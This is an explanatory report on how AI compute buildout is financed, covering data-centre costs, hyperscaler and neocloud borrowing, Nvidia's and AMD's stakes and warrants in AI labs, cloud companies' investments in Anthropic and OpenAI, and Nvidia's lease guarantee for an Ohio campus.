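# Circular vendor financing of AI compute, and what a credit unwind would mean for frontier AI

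## Who builds AI computing capacity and where the money comes from

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, housed in data centres that supply electricity and cooling. The industry calls this capacity "compute". It is very expensive, and the companies that sell it have begun to help their customers pay. A chipmaker might buy shares in a company that rents out its chips, or promise to repay that company's loan if it cannot. Both are forms of vendor financing, in which a seller provides money or credit support that lets a customer buy its products. This is usually called circular financing when the seller also holds a stake in the customer, so that the seller's money returns to it as revenue.

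The practice matters even to people who own no shares in these companies, because compute is one of the main inputs to AI progress. If lenders and sellers pulled back (a credit unwind), AI developers could have less compute than they plan on. Governments that hope to steer AI by controlling or tracking chips (compute governance) would also have to deal with different owners in a different market. How likely this is depends on who pays for the chips today.

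### From the user back to the chip

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. People pay them for subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT, and businesses pay them when their software sends requests to a model. The labs need compute to train each model and more to answer every request. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, often under multi-year contracts.

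Some of those cloud companies are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and technology firms, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Others are neoclouds, younger companies like CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips and rely heavily on borrowing. Both buy chips and install them in data centres. They build some of these themselves and lease others from data-centre developers, which find land, secure grid connections and put up the buildings. Developers buy from construction firms, utilities and makers of electrical and cooling equipment. They typically own the building, while the tenant provides the chips.

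The chips are most often Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the standard hardware for AI. Nvidia designs them and outsources the manufacturing, chiefly to TSMC in Taiwan, which buys its most advanced production machines from a very small number of suppliers.

Some companies span more than one link in the chain. Alphabet designs chips, runs a cloud and owns Google DeepMind, and it can pay for its own frontier models out of advertising revenue. OpenAI has no comparable revenue to draw on.

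### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt (GW) campus costs about $41 billion. The estimate is based on a 200-megawatt campus, which uses as much electricity as 170,000 average American households. That campus costs roughly $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. It holds around 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or some 84,000 GPUs at 72 per rack. The racks cost about $4 million each, or $4.7 billion altogether. That is well over half the cost of the campus, which gives a chip designer like Nvidia a reason to want its customers to stay funded.

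Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 GW by 2032 and another 118 GW after that, with about $10.3 trillion of spending between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of US GDP a year. Railway investment averaged about 2.4% of GDP from 1865 to 1890, and the telecom and fibre boom of 1996 to 2003 averaged 0.8%, according to the March 2026 draft in which Van Nieuwerburgh first set out the estimate. That draft put the AI buildout at 2.8% of GDP, so the projection grew by more than a quarter in six months. The number of gigawatts is much less certain than the cost per gigawatt, because the projection relies on announced and planned projects, and developers never finish many of the projects they announce.

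### How to borrow $27 billion

A company can pay for a data centre with equity or with debt. Equity is money from owners, who share in the profits and have no right to get their money back. The company must repay debt with interest, whether or not the project earns anything. A borrower that fails to pay as agreed is in default, and the lender can then seize the collateral, the property the borrower pledged against the loan.

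Rating agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay their debts. Debt rated BBB minus or better on S&P's scale is investment grade. Lower-rated debt is called high yield because lenders want more interest for the greater risk. Companies can also borrow from private credit funds instead of banks or public bond markets. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the large economies, describes asset managers running these funds with money from insurers and pension funds, and warns that the market has not yet been through a prolonged downturn.

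The financing of Hyperion, a 2 GW data centre that Meta is building, illustrates most of these terms. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Meta sold 80% of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. The joint venture, Beignet, then raised $27 billion of debt in October 2025 through special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to hold particular assets and the debt raised against them. The project is worth about $30 billion, so debt covers 90% of it. If its value fell by 10%, the owners would lose all their equity, and the lenders would bear any further loss. Meta's own debt ratio was 25% at the time.

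Lenders accepted this because Meta is the tenant. It has signed up for a series of four-year leases starting in 2029, and it has guaranteed a minimum value for the property if it leaves early. Because of these commitments, S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. The interest rate was 6.58%, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on an ordinary bond, which adds over $5 billion in interest over the life of the debt. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its books. Under American accounting rules, it reports neither the future leases nor the guarantee as a liability, although it is certain to pay on one or the other.

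Such promises are off-balance-sheet obligations. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank owned by the world's central banks, called them "shadow borrowing" in March 2026 because they work much like debt and mostly sit outside the company's accounts. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, counts more than $3 trillion of them at seven large technology companies.

Hyperion's $30 billion for 2 GW works out to $15 billion per gigawatt. That is far below the benchmark campus's total of $41 billion per gigawatt, but close to the $13 billion for its building and power portions. The outside lenders therefore appear to have paid for the buildings and power, leaving Meta to fund the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh describes this as the general pattern, with hyperscalers buying computing equipment largely with their own funds and using outside debt for buildings and power. Loans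 secured on chips are newer, and they are riskier because chips lose value much faster than buildings.

### Why the next dollar is a borrowed one

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for nearly everything out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in after running costs and before investment. Combined capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections above $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

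A company that brings in $100 and invests $80 may still borrow, because debt is cheap or because it wants to buy back shares. If its lenders disappear, it can keep building as before. If the same company invests $105, it is $5 short even if it pays its shareholders nothing, and every further dollar of construction has to come from outside. Cash flow still covers 95% of the bill, but the cost and availability of credit now determine whether the company builds the last 5% and anything beyond it. Economists would say that credit has become the marginal source of funds.

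The hyperscalers have some slack because they hold cash reserves and could cut dividends and buybacks before cutting construction. The five also differ considerably, and a combined figure doesn't show that some reached that point earlier than others. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin from January, predicted that the size of the investment would push companies from cash flow to debt, with private credit growing quickly, though it rated the risks to financial stability as moderate.

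Borrowing to fund AI computing grew quickly, according to Federal Reserve figures from November 2026. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, as Lichtenberg reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). Such debt rose from less than 6% of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. The Fed puts the outstanding publicly traded corporate debt at more than $1.1 trillion. The year's issuance implies that much of this debt is less than a year old and so has never been through a bad market. The Fed also found that strong cash flows had limited the hyperscalers' need to borrow until this year, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

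The Bank of England's estimate of the share is much smaller. It expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8% of investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The two central banks are measuring different things. The Bank of England's 8% covers only hyperscalers, and it implies a total market of about $3.8 trillion, which must include many borrowers that the Fed leaves out. The Fed's 31% is the better guide to AI's current share of ordinary corporate lending in the United States.

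### Three kinds of money

The effect of a loss of credit would depend more on whose ability to pay backs the debt than on the type of loan. Hyperscalers fund some capacity from their cash flow. Other capacity is funded by borrowing against a strong company's credit, whether that company issues the bonds itself or backs another issuer's, as Meta does at Hyperion. Weak companies borrow to fund the rest. They have low credit ratings or none, so they must use their contracts and chips to persuade lenders.

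Nobody seems to have published a split along these lines. The figures above allow a crude one for 2026.

| Source of money | Working | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' cash flow | $800bn of capital spending, less $305bn of bonds | $495bn | 42% |
| Hyperscalers' AI bonds | Bank of England estimate | $305bn | 26% |
| All other computing debt | $680bn on the Fed's count, less $305bn | $375bn | 32% |

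The last row mixes strong borrowers with weak ones. Technology companies with investment-grade ratings issued most of the $680 billion, according to 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a summary of the Fed's report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Everyone else therefore borrowed at most $340 billion, or 29% of the total in the table. Some of that 29% belongs to vehicles like Beignet, which borrow against a strong tenant's credit. But the Fed says private credit deals make total debt hard to measure, and weak companies use private credit heavily. A reasonable guess is that cash flow funds about two-fifths of the spending, strong companies' credit another two-fifths, and weak companies' borrowing the last fifth.

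This estimate is only a guess. The first row is too high because hyperscalers' capital spending includes things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The Fed's count stops in October, while the other two figures run to December. The figures leave out outside equity, some of the new debt will have replaced old debt, and money that companies raised in 2026 will often pay for capacity that opens in 2027 or later.

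Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that hyperscalers' additional compute would need $2.9 trillion over 2025–2028, with more than half coming from outside capital and a little under half from the hyperscalers' own funds. That split roughly matches the table. But the forecast was far too low for borrowing by companies with strong credit. Van Nieuwerburgh cites it as allowing about $200 billion for corporate bonds over the four years, and the hyperscalers look set to pass that in 2026 alone.

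The financially strong companies also depend on the weaker ones more than the table suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, and in Van Nieuwerburgh's account they could not support financing on this scale alone. They rent computing capacity from hyperscalers and in effect rely on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness. If a lab stopped paying, the hyperscaler would still own the chips and owe the debt, but it would have lost the customer it built the data centre for.

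### The argument about a credit unwind

The case for worrying about a credit unwind has four steps: credit pays for a large part of new compute, lenders could withdraw that credit, compute would then fall short of what AI companies have planned, and frontier AI would advance more slowly as a result. The BIS endorsed something close to the first three steps in its annual report of June 2026, warning that disappointing returns could cause a sudden pullback in funding and turn the investment boom into a long slump, according to 张's *国际清算银行：AI泡沫与“循环融资”崩塌*.

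Any of the steps could fail. If cash flow covers two-fifths of the spending, much of the construction would continue even after a severe loss of credit. Lenders might stop funding neoclouds but keep buying Microsoft's bonds. In many places, new data centres are held up by a shortage of electric power, so some funding could be lost there without causing further delay. Chips that are already running do not stop when their owner defaults, because someone else can buy them. A lab with less compute than it wanted can still prioritise training its next model and limit how much compute its users get.

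The effect of a credit withdrawal therefore depends on how far it goes. In the mildest case, only weak borrowers lose access, which affects perhaps a fifth of the funding. In a harsher case, every borrower below investment grade loses access, as do the labs that still lose money and need investors to cover the rent on their computing capacity. In the worst case, the hyperscalers also cut their own spending, which puts even the two-fifths funded from cash flow at risk.

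## Vendor financing and circular deals

Car companies have used vendor financing for about a century, lending drivers the price of a car. Similarly, the chip designer Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and also offers to finance the rent, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). In circular financing, the vendor also takes a stake in its customer. If Nvidia buys new shares in OpenAI and OpenAI spends the money on Nvidia's chips, the cash returns to Nvidia, which now owns part of OpenAI, and OpenAI has the chips.

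Journalists sometimes call almost any deal between two AI companies circular, so it helps to know what falls outside the definition.

### Deals that look similar

Suppose two startups each buy $5 million of advertising from the other. Both report $5 million of revenue, though nobody outside the pair has paid for anything. This is round-tripping, and it is illegal if the two arrange it secretly to mislead investors. The fibre-optic company Global Crossing did something similar before it went bankrupt. *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025) describes how Global Crossing paid other companies for services while they bought equipment of equal value from it, often at the end of a quarter when it needed to hit a revenue target. In vendor financing, by contrast, the product is real and moves in one direction. The customer gets chips it wants to use,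 and the seller gets a claim on the customer instead of cash.

An ordinary strategic investment is not tied to purchases from the investor. Nvidia paid $5 billion for 4% of Intel in 2025, but Intel mostly makes chips that work alongside Nvidia's, so there is little reason to expect Intel to spend the money on Nvidia's products. Nvidia also invests in its own suppliers, which helps them produce more for Nvidia to sell. Totals for Nvidia's investments therefore overstate how much it invests in its customers.

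A volume discount also makes chips more affordable, but the seller takes the whole cost at once, as lower revenue. If the customer goes bankrupt a year later, the seller loses nothing more on the discount. With a prepayment, the customer finances the seller by paying before delivery, and bears the loss if the seller fails.

### How the seller books the sale

A company that owns shares in its customer can usually still report its sales to that customer in full. American accounting rules let a seller record revenue once it has handed over the goods and will probably collect the money, and they treat the shares as a separate matter. What counts is the size of the stake:

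- Below about 20%, the seller normally has no significant influence over the customer, and all the revenue stands.
- Between about 20% and 50%, the seller uses the equity method. It reports its share of the customer's profits and losses as its own, and it postpones the same share of its profit on any goods the customer still holds.
- Above 50%, the two companies normally publish a single set of accounts, and sales between them disappear.

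Microsoft has used the equity method for OpenAI, of which it held about 27% after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are below the 20% line. Their agreements cap their ownership at 12% and 14.99%, although Zinner notes that each can waive its own cap.

The rules are meant to catch disguised discounts. If a seller pays $10 billion for $8 billion worth of its customer's shares, it must treat the extra $2 billion as a price cut and subtract it from revenue. The same applies if it overpays for the customer's services. According to Kahn, Nvidia agreed in 2025 to rent about 10,000 of its own chips back from the neocloud Lambda for $1.3 billion over four years, which works out to about $3.70 per chip per hour. Nvidia can book that rent as an ordinary expense only up to the fair price. Rental rates are fairly easy to check, but nobody can look up the fair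 price of shares in a private lab, and the largest sums have gone into those shares.

The stake's value in the seller's accounts can change after the sale. A seller values listed shares at the market price. It can carry unlisted shares at cost until the company sells similar shares at a different price, or until the stake is clearly worth less. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, and Fortune (2026) attributes $12.3 billion of that to a revaluation after Anthropic's latest funding round. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) points out that an investor's gain can also appear as a loss for the lab. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, mostly because notes that convert into its shares had become more valuable, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Neither the change in the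 notes' value nor Amazon's gains involved a cash payment.

### $10 billion out and back

Take a chipmaker with a gross margin of 75%, meaning that it spends $25 on production for every $100 of sales. (Nvidia reported 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026.) It buys $10 billion of new shares in a customer, and the customer spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. Leaving out tax and overheads, the deal looks like this:

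| Step | Chipmaker's accounts | Chipmaker's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the shares | Stake carried at $10bn | −$10bn |
| Sells the chips | Revenue of $10bn | +$10bn |
| Makes the chips | Cost of $2.5bn | −$2.5bn |
| Position after the sale | Profit of $7.5bn, stake of $10bn | −$2.5bn |
| The stake becomes worthless | Write-off of $10bn | No change |
| Final result | Loss of $2.5bn | −$2.5bn |

The chipmaker's final loss is the $2.5 billion it spent making the chips, whereas an outside investor who had paid $10 billion for the same shares would have lost all of it. The chipmaker breaks even if the shares keep just a quarter of their value, so it can afford to back customers that a bank would turn away. The timing also makes its results look better. The $7.5 billion of profit arrives in the year of the sale, while the write-off might come three years later, as an item that many investors ignore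 as a one-off. The $10 billion stays in the first year's reported revenue even after the write-off.

All this assumes that the chipmaker would not otherwise have sold those chips. Suppose chips are scarce and another buyer would pay $10 billion of its own money for them. Selling to that buyer would leave the chipmaker with $7.5 billion in cash after production costs. If it finances the weaker customer instead and its stake turns out to be worthless, it loses the $2.5 billion it spent on production. The chipmaker is then $10 billion worse off than if it had sold to the other buyer, which is the same amount the outside investor lost.

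The actual cost is probably in between. If other buyers would have taken a share *s* of the chips at full price, a failed investment costs the chipmaker $2.5 billion + *s* × $7.5 billion. If *s* is one half, the cost is $6.25 billion.

The same number determines how much the financing inflates sales. When *s* is close to 1, the chipmaker would have sold nearly everything anyway, and its financing mostly affects who gets the chips. The chipmaker could still have good reasons to care who gets them. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so Nvidia benefits from having large customers that don't.

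Nvidia has mostly been able to sell whatever supply it can get. Its quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, and its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A company doesn't usually order that much unless it expects to sell it.

### What Nvidia and AMD agreed to

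A September 2025 letter of intent between Nvidia and OpenAI made the term "circular" widely known among investors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is turning GPUs into capital, but questions exist around sustainability* describes a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion over several years as OpenAI installed 10 GW of Nvidia systems, in exchange for non-voting shares. This would have been a very pure form of circular financing, because each payment was tied to more of Nvidia's hardware.

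But the letter of intent was not a contract, and the companies did not carry it out as described. Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in OpenAI in 2026, along with $10 billion in Anthropic. The OpenAI investment still fits the definition, because OpenAI spends far more than it earns, much of it on compute that runs on Nvidia's chips. But the investment is less closely tied to Nvidia's sales, since OpenAI can also spend the money on salaries or a competitor's chips.

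Those two investments greatly enlarged Nvidia's unlisted holdings, which grew from $3 billion to $42 billion in the year to April 2026, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia’s chips may be novel, but its ‘circular financing’ isn’t*. The increase is close to the $40 billion Nvidia had announced for the two labs. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, reported that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, against $4.95 billion a year earlier. That is nearly as much as the $61.2 billion it spent buying back its own shares. The stakes have added little to its profits so far, with net gains of $1.8 billion in the latest quarter, when net income was $65.3 billion.

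Nvidia's dealings with CoreWeave are smaller but easier to classify. Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave in mid-2025 and bought another $2 billion of shares in January 2026. CoreWeave rents out Nvidia's chips, so there is little doubt that the money goes toward buying them. Most of CoreWeave's chip budget must still come from elsewhere. By September 2025 it had bought at least 250,000 GPUs, which Kahn values at about $7.5 billion, while Nvidia's stake was worth about $3 billion even after CoreWeave's shares had risen. Nvidia has also promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, which is a form of guarantee.

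In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI gets nothing until it has installed the first gigawatt of AMD's chips. To collect all the shares, it must buy 6 GW, and AMD's share price must reach $600. At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmark campus needs about $28 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt, so if AMD's equipment costs about the same, the shares would be worth more than half of what OpenAI spent on it.

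This is a volume discount paid in shares. AMD puts up no cash, and OpenAI has to fund the first gigawatt itself, although it could later sell AMD shares to help pay for the rest. AMD must also account for the warrants as a discount, by subtracting their estimated value from its revenue. AMD gave Meta similar warrants in February 2026, and these are even harder to see as financing because Meta can pay for chips out of its advertising income. News stories nevertheless put AMD's deal in the same diagrams as Nvidia's, and the economics blogger Noah Smith cited this as a sign of people using "circular" sloppily.

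### The cloud companies' stakes in the labs

Microsoft set the pattern by investing $10 billion in OpenAI after ChatGPT's success, and OpenAI became a major customer of its cloud, as DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) recounts. Amazon and Google then did the same with Anthropic. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, gave the terms in unusual detail. Zinner lists both what the suppliers put in and what Anthropic must spend with them whether or not it uses the capacity:

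| Supplier | Shares bought in 2026 | Further financing on offer | Anthropic's minimum spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0bn | Up to $20bn | $114.5bn by July 2033 |
| Amazon | $5.0bn | Up to $15bn | $110.0bn by April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Not disclosed | None listed | $44.9bn by May 2033 |

If Google paid out the full $30 billion it has offered, that would cover 26% of what Anthropic must spend with Google. Amazon's $20 billion would cover 18% of what Anthropic must spend with Amazon, or 25% including the $8 billion Amazon committed in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic has to get the remaining money, roughly three-quarters in each case, from customers or other investors.

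Of the deals in the table, Amazon's further financing most resembles Nvidia's original letter to OpenAI. Anthropic can draw it $5 billion at a time as it reaches milestones for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Google's further financing depends partly on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, which it has so far exceeded. This condition protects Google, but it also makes the money easiest to get when Anthropic's sales are strong and it needs the money least.

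Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they come due, Amazon can choose to deduct the repayment from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Amazon is therefore Anthropic's supplier, shareholder, lender and customer, and some of the revenue Anthropic reports from Amazon might reduce its debt instead of bringing in cash.

### The case that demand is inflated

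Todd Castagno, an accountant at Morgan Stanley, has warned that circular deals can inflate demand and valuations without creating economic value, according to Quartz. His argument holds only if sellers give their customers a lot of money, the customers spend it on the sellers' products, they would have bought less without it, and investors mistake the extra sales for independent demand. If so, sales should fall sharply once the sellers stop funding their customers.

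Nvidia invested $58.1 billion over nine months, while its revenue for the last six months alone was $212 billion. If all the invested money had come back as orders, those orders would still be less than 27% of sales for the same nine months. The real share must be smaller, because some of the money went to companies that aren't customers and some is still in the labs' bank accounts. These figures exclude Nvidia's guarantees, which stood at $118 billion in October, mostly for one project in Ohio. The guarantees cost Nvidia no cash unless the borrower fails.

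It is harder to say whether customers would have bought less without Nvidia's financing. The scarcity of chips suggests that Nvidia would have sold most of them anyway, but each dollar it invests may attract several more. NewStreet Research estimated in 2025 that every $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI would bring it $35 billion of chip purchases or lease payments, leaving $25 billion to come from other sources. Kahn reports that startups had paid up to 15% interest to finance data centres, against 6% to 9% for a company like Microsoft, and that Nvidia's backing brought OpenAI and CoreWeave close to the lower rates. On $25 billion of debt, paying 8% instead of 15% saves $1.75 billion a year. Counting only the cash Nvidia invests could therefore miss much of its effect on demand.

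The Financial Times objects to the word "circular" because it implies that money goes round and nothing comes of it. In its view these are ordinary vendor financing deals, because Nvidia gets the revenue and still has a stake in a company. This is a good answer to the claim that the sales are fake, but it does little to address the worry that they are fragile. The newspaper accepts that a seller who finances its customers suffers a "double blow" when they fail, losing both the customer and the investment. It expects Nvidia to survive one or two such failures because the company's operations bring in around $200 billion of cash a year.

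Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, argued that the deals are closer to a car company's loans to its customers than to round-tripping. OpenAI pays Nvidia for chips but sells it nothing comparable, so neither company is inflating the other's sales. Nvidia can also raise money more cheaply than OpenAI, so it makes sense for Nvidia to raise it. Against the concern that the deals fool investors, Smith noted that Nvidia's share price had not jumped when it announced the $100 billion plan.

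Smith was more worried about leverage. Nvidia already depends on AI for nearly all of its revenue, and buying shares in AI companies adds to that exposure. But the investments also spread its risk across more companies, since four customers provided more than half of its revenue in one quarter of 2025. Smith concluded that the deals leave the industry more exposed to a general AI crash but less exposed to the failure of any one company.

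Nvidia's customer base has diversified somewhat since then. Its data-centre sales to customers other than hyperscalers roughly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, and made up 44% of the data-centre total. However, many of these customers depend on one another. CoreWeave rents capacity to OpenAI, and Nvidia owns part of both companies. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose money on both, which is the sort of single-company risk that Smith thought the deals would reduce.

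*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) is more hostile to the cloud companies. Grogan argues that a normal investor wants a startup to keep its computing bill down, but a cloud company that invests in its own customer does not, because it collects the payments. High spending also helps to justify a higher valuation at the startup's next funding round. Grogan adds that Amazon valued its Anthropic stake with its own internal models. In March 2026, Grogan argued that the whole structure was collapsing.

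It did not collapse. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the stock market now sets its share price, which Amazon cannot choose. Grogan's point about incentives is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's computing costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later because revenue grew faster than the capacity it had already committed to. The fall is not evidence that Anthropic or its suppliers tried to economise.

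### Who pays the labs

The dispute is mainly about where the labs' money comes from. If people and businesses with no stake in the industry pay for what the labs spend, demand for chips is real, however complicated the financing looks. If investors pay for it, demand will last only as long as they are willing to keep funding the labs.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 on revenue of $35 billion, and another $40 billion in 2027 on revenue of $105 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Adding burn to revenue gives a rough figure for total spending. For the third quarter, the table uses OpenAI's operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*) and Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 11% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

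| Lab and period | Revenue | Spending | Revenue as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 forecast | $35bn | $80bn | 44% |
| OpenAI, 2027 forecast | $105bn | $145bn | 72% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10bn | $20.9bn | 48% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8bn | $15.0bn | 112% |

Together the two labs covered about three-quarters of their third-quarter costs. If stock-based pay counts as a cost, the share is closer to two-thirds, Anthropic's profit becomes a loss of $567 million, and OpenAI's loss rises to about $13.5 billion.

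The charge looks wrong for Anthropic at present. It took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute, and it had positive operating cash flow over the first half of the year. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion in total from investors and still held $131 billion. Most of the money that Amazon, Google and others invested cannot have come back to them as revenue, because Anthropic hasn't spent it.

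By contrast, investors paid for about half of OpenAI's spending. In the first quarter, its revenue was $5.7 billion and the cost of serving customers, mainly running its models, was $3.5 billion, according to 龙 (2026) in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Research and development, which includes training new models, cost another $8.6 billion. These figures suggest that users' payments more than cover the compute they use, and that investors fund most of the work on the next model.

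These figures have two weaknesses. Microsoft, Amazon and Google buy Anthropic's models for their own products, so not all of its revenue is independent. Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud companies differently. When a customer spends $1 on models through a cloud company, Anthropic reports the whole dollar and OpenAI reports only its cut of about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic then records the cloud company's share as a cost, which adds the same amount to its revenue and its spending. This pushes Anthropic's ratio closer to 100% but doesn't affect its profit.

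OpenAI's forecasts deserve more suspicion. Its revenue for the first three quarters implies about $12.6 billion for the fourth, and it would have to average more than twice that per quarter in 2027 to reach $105 billion for the year. In October it put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Its forecast for total cash burn over 2026 and 2027 has risen only slightly, from $82 billion in June to $85 billion now, but much more of the total now falls in 2026. In June it expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027.

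A bigger problem is that cloud companies buy chips up front, while the labs pay for them over many years. Nvidia's sales in 2026 therefore depend on what the labs have promised to spend later. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had promised cloud companies about $665 billion. According to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), its compute plan grew from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, and it expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. If the plan covers the same years, investors would have to supply about a third of the $856 billion. Anthropic has signed contracts worth $630 billion, and Tully reports that it cannot cancel 70% of them. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $67 billion a year. Its customers can pay for the compute it uses now, but it needs many more customers to pay for what it has ordered.

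OpenAI is already finding investors harder to persuade. It has given them extra time to join a scaled-back $20 billion funding round, and borrowing is expensive without a credit rating. In early December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) appeared alongside news of unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, signs that chips may soon stop being scarce. If they do, financing a customer who later fails would cost Nvidia closer to $2.5 billion than $10 billion for every $10 billion of chips. Nvidia would then have the most to gain from lending to customers when they were least likely to repay.

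## Guarantees, backstops and promised resale values

Nvidia can help fund a customer without giving it money. A chipmaker or cloud company can promise to pay a weaker company's bills if that company fails, a promise the industry calls a backstop. Lenders will then finance a data centre they would otherwise have refused, just as a landlord will accept a student with no income if a parent co-signs the lease. The stronger company pays nothing at first, and the backstop often barely shows in its accounts.

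### What each promise covers

Under a lease guarantee, the guarantor pays the tenant's rent if the tenant goes bankrupt, or misses a payment and doesn't make it up in the time allowed.

A promise to rent unsold capacity protects a cloud company that cannot find enough customers, because the guarantor has to pay for whatever nobody else rents. The guarantor can have to pay even in a fairly mild slump, since nobody needs to default first.

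In a residual value guarantee, the guarantor promises that an asset will be worth at least a set amount at a future date. If a building guaranteed at $10 billion sells for $7 billion, the guarantor pays the missing $3 billion. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) links these guarantees to the short life of AI hardware. Chips stay useful for only four to six years, so technology companies prefer short leases, while the people financing the building want to know who will pay for it after the lease ends.

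American accounting rules treat the promises differently:

| Promise | What triggers payment | What the accounts usually show before then |
|---|---|---|
| Lease guarantee | The tenant goes bankrupt or fails to pay | An estimated fair value, often far below the maximum, with the maximum in the notes |
| Promise to rent unsold capacity | The cloud company lacks customers | A commitment in the notes, which becomes an expense as the guarantor pays for capacity |
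| Tenant's residual value guarantee | The asset is worth less than the promised sum | No liability until a payment becomes probable |

The first two rows depend heavily on judgement. To put a fair value on a guarantee for OpenAI, an accountant has to estimate how likely OpenAI is to fail over the next two decades.

### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

The largest guarantee of this sort supports the PORTS-Pike campus in southern Ohio. SB Energy, a developer belonging to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years.

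In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for the project, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. The developer could then borrow more cheaply than it could with only OpenAI's commitment behind the loan. Investors reacted much as if Nvidia were taking on the debt itself. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning, and the cost of insuring its bonds against default had its largest intraday rise since that insurance began trading actively the previous November.

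The deal Nvidia signed in August was much smaller. Nvidia (2026) announced that it would support the land, power and "shell" (the building without its computing equipment) for the first 4.25 GW of an 8 GW campus, with an option on the rest. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's computing systems. Nvidia also agreed to buy $1.5 billion of SB Energy's shares.

Nvidia capped the guarantee at $105 billion, although Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026) gives the reduced figure as $120 billion. If the July plan's $250 billion guarantee covered all 8 GW, covering only 4.25 GW would alone have reduced it to $133 billion, so most of the reduction may have come from guaranteeing less capacity.

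The cap is almost $25 billion per gigawatt, nearly twice the $13 billion cost of the building and power for Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmark campus. One reason is that Nvidia has guaranteed more than construction. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* lists power procurement and transmission among the costs covered. Rent also has to cover the developer's interest and profit.

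The contract is titled "residual value guaranty", but it has the triggers of a lease guarantee. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nvidia pays if the tenant becomes insolvent or misses payments and doesn't make them up. Nvidia redacted the tenant's name in the public copy, but its own announcement names OpenAI as the customer.

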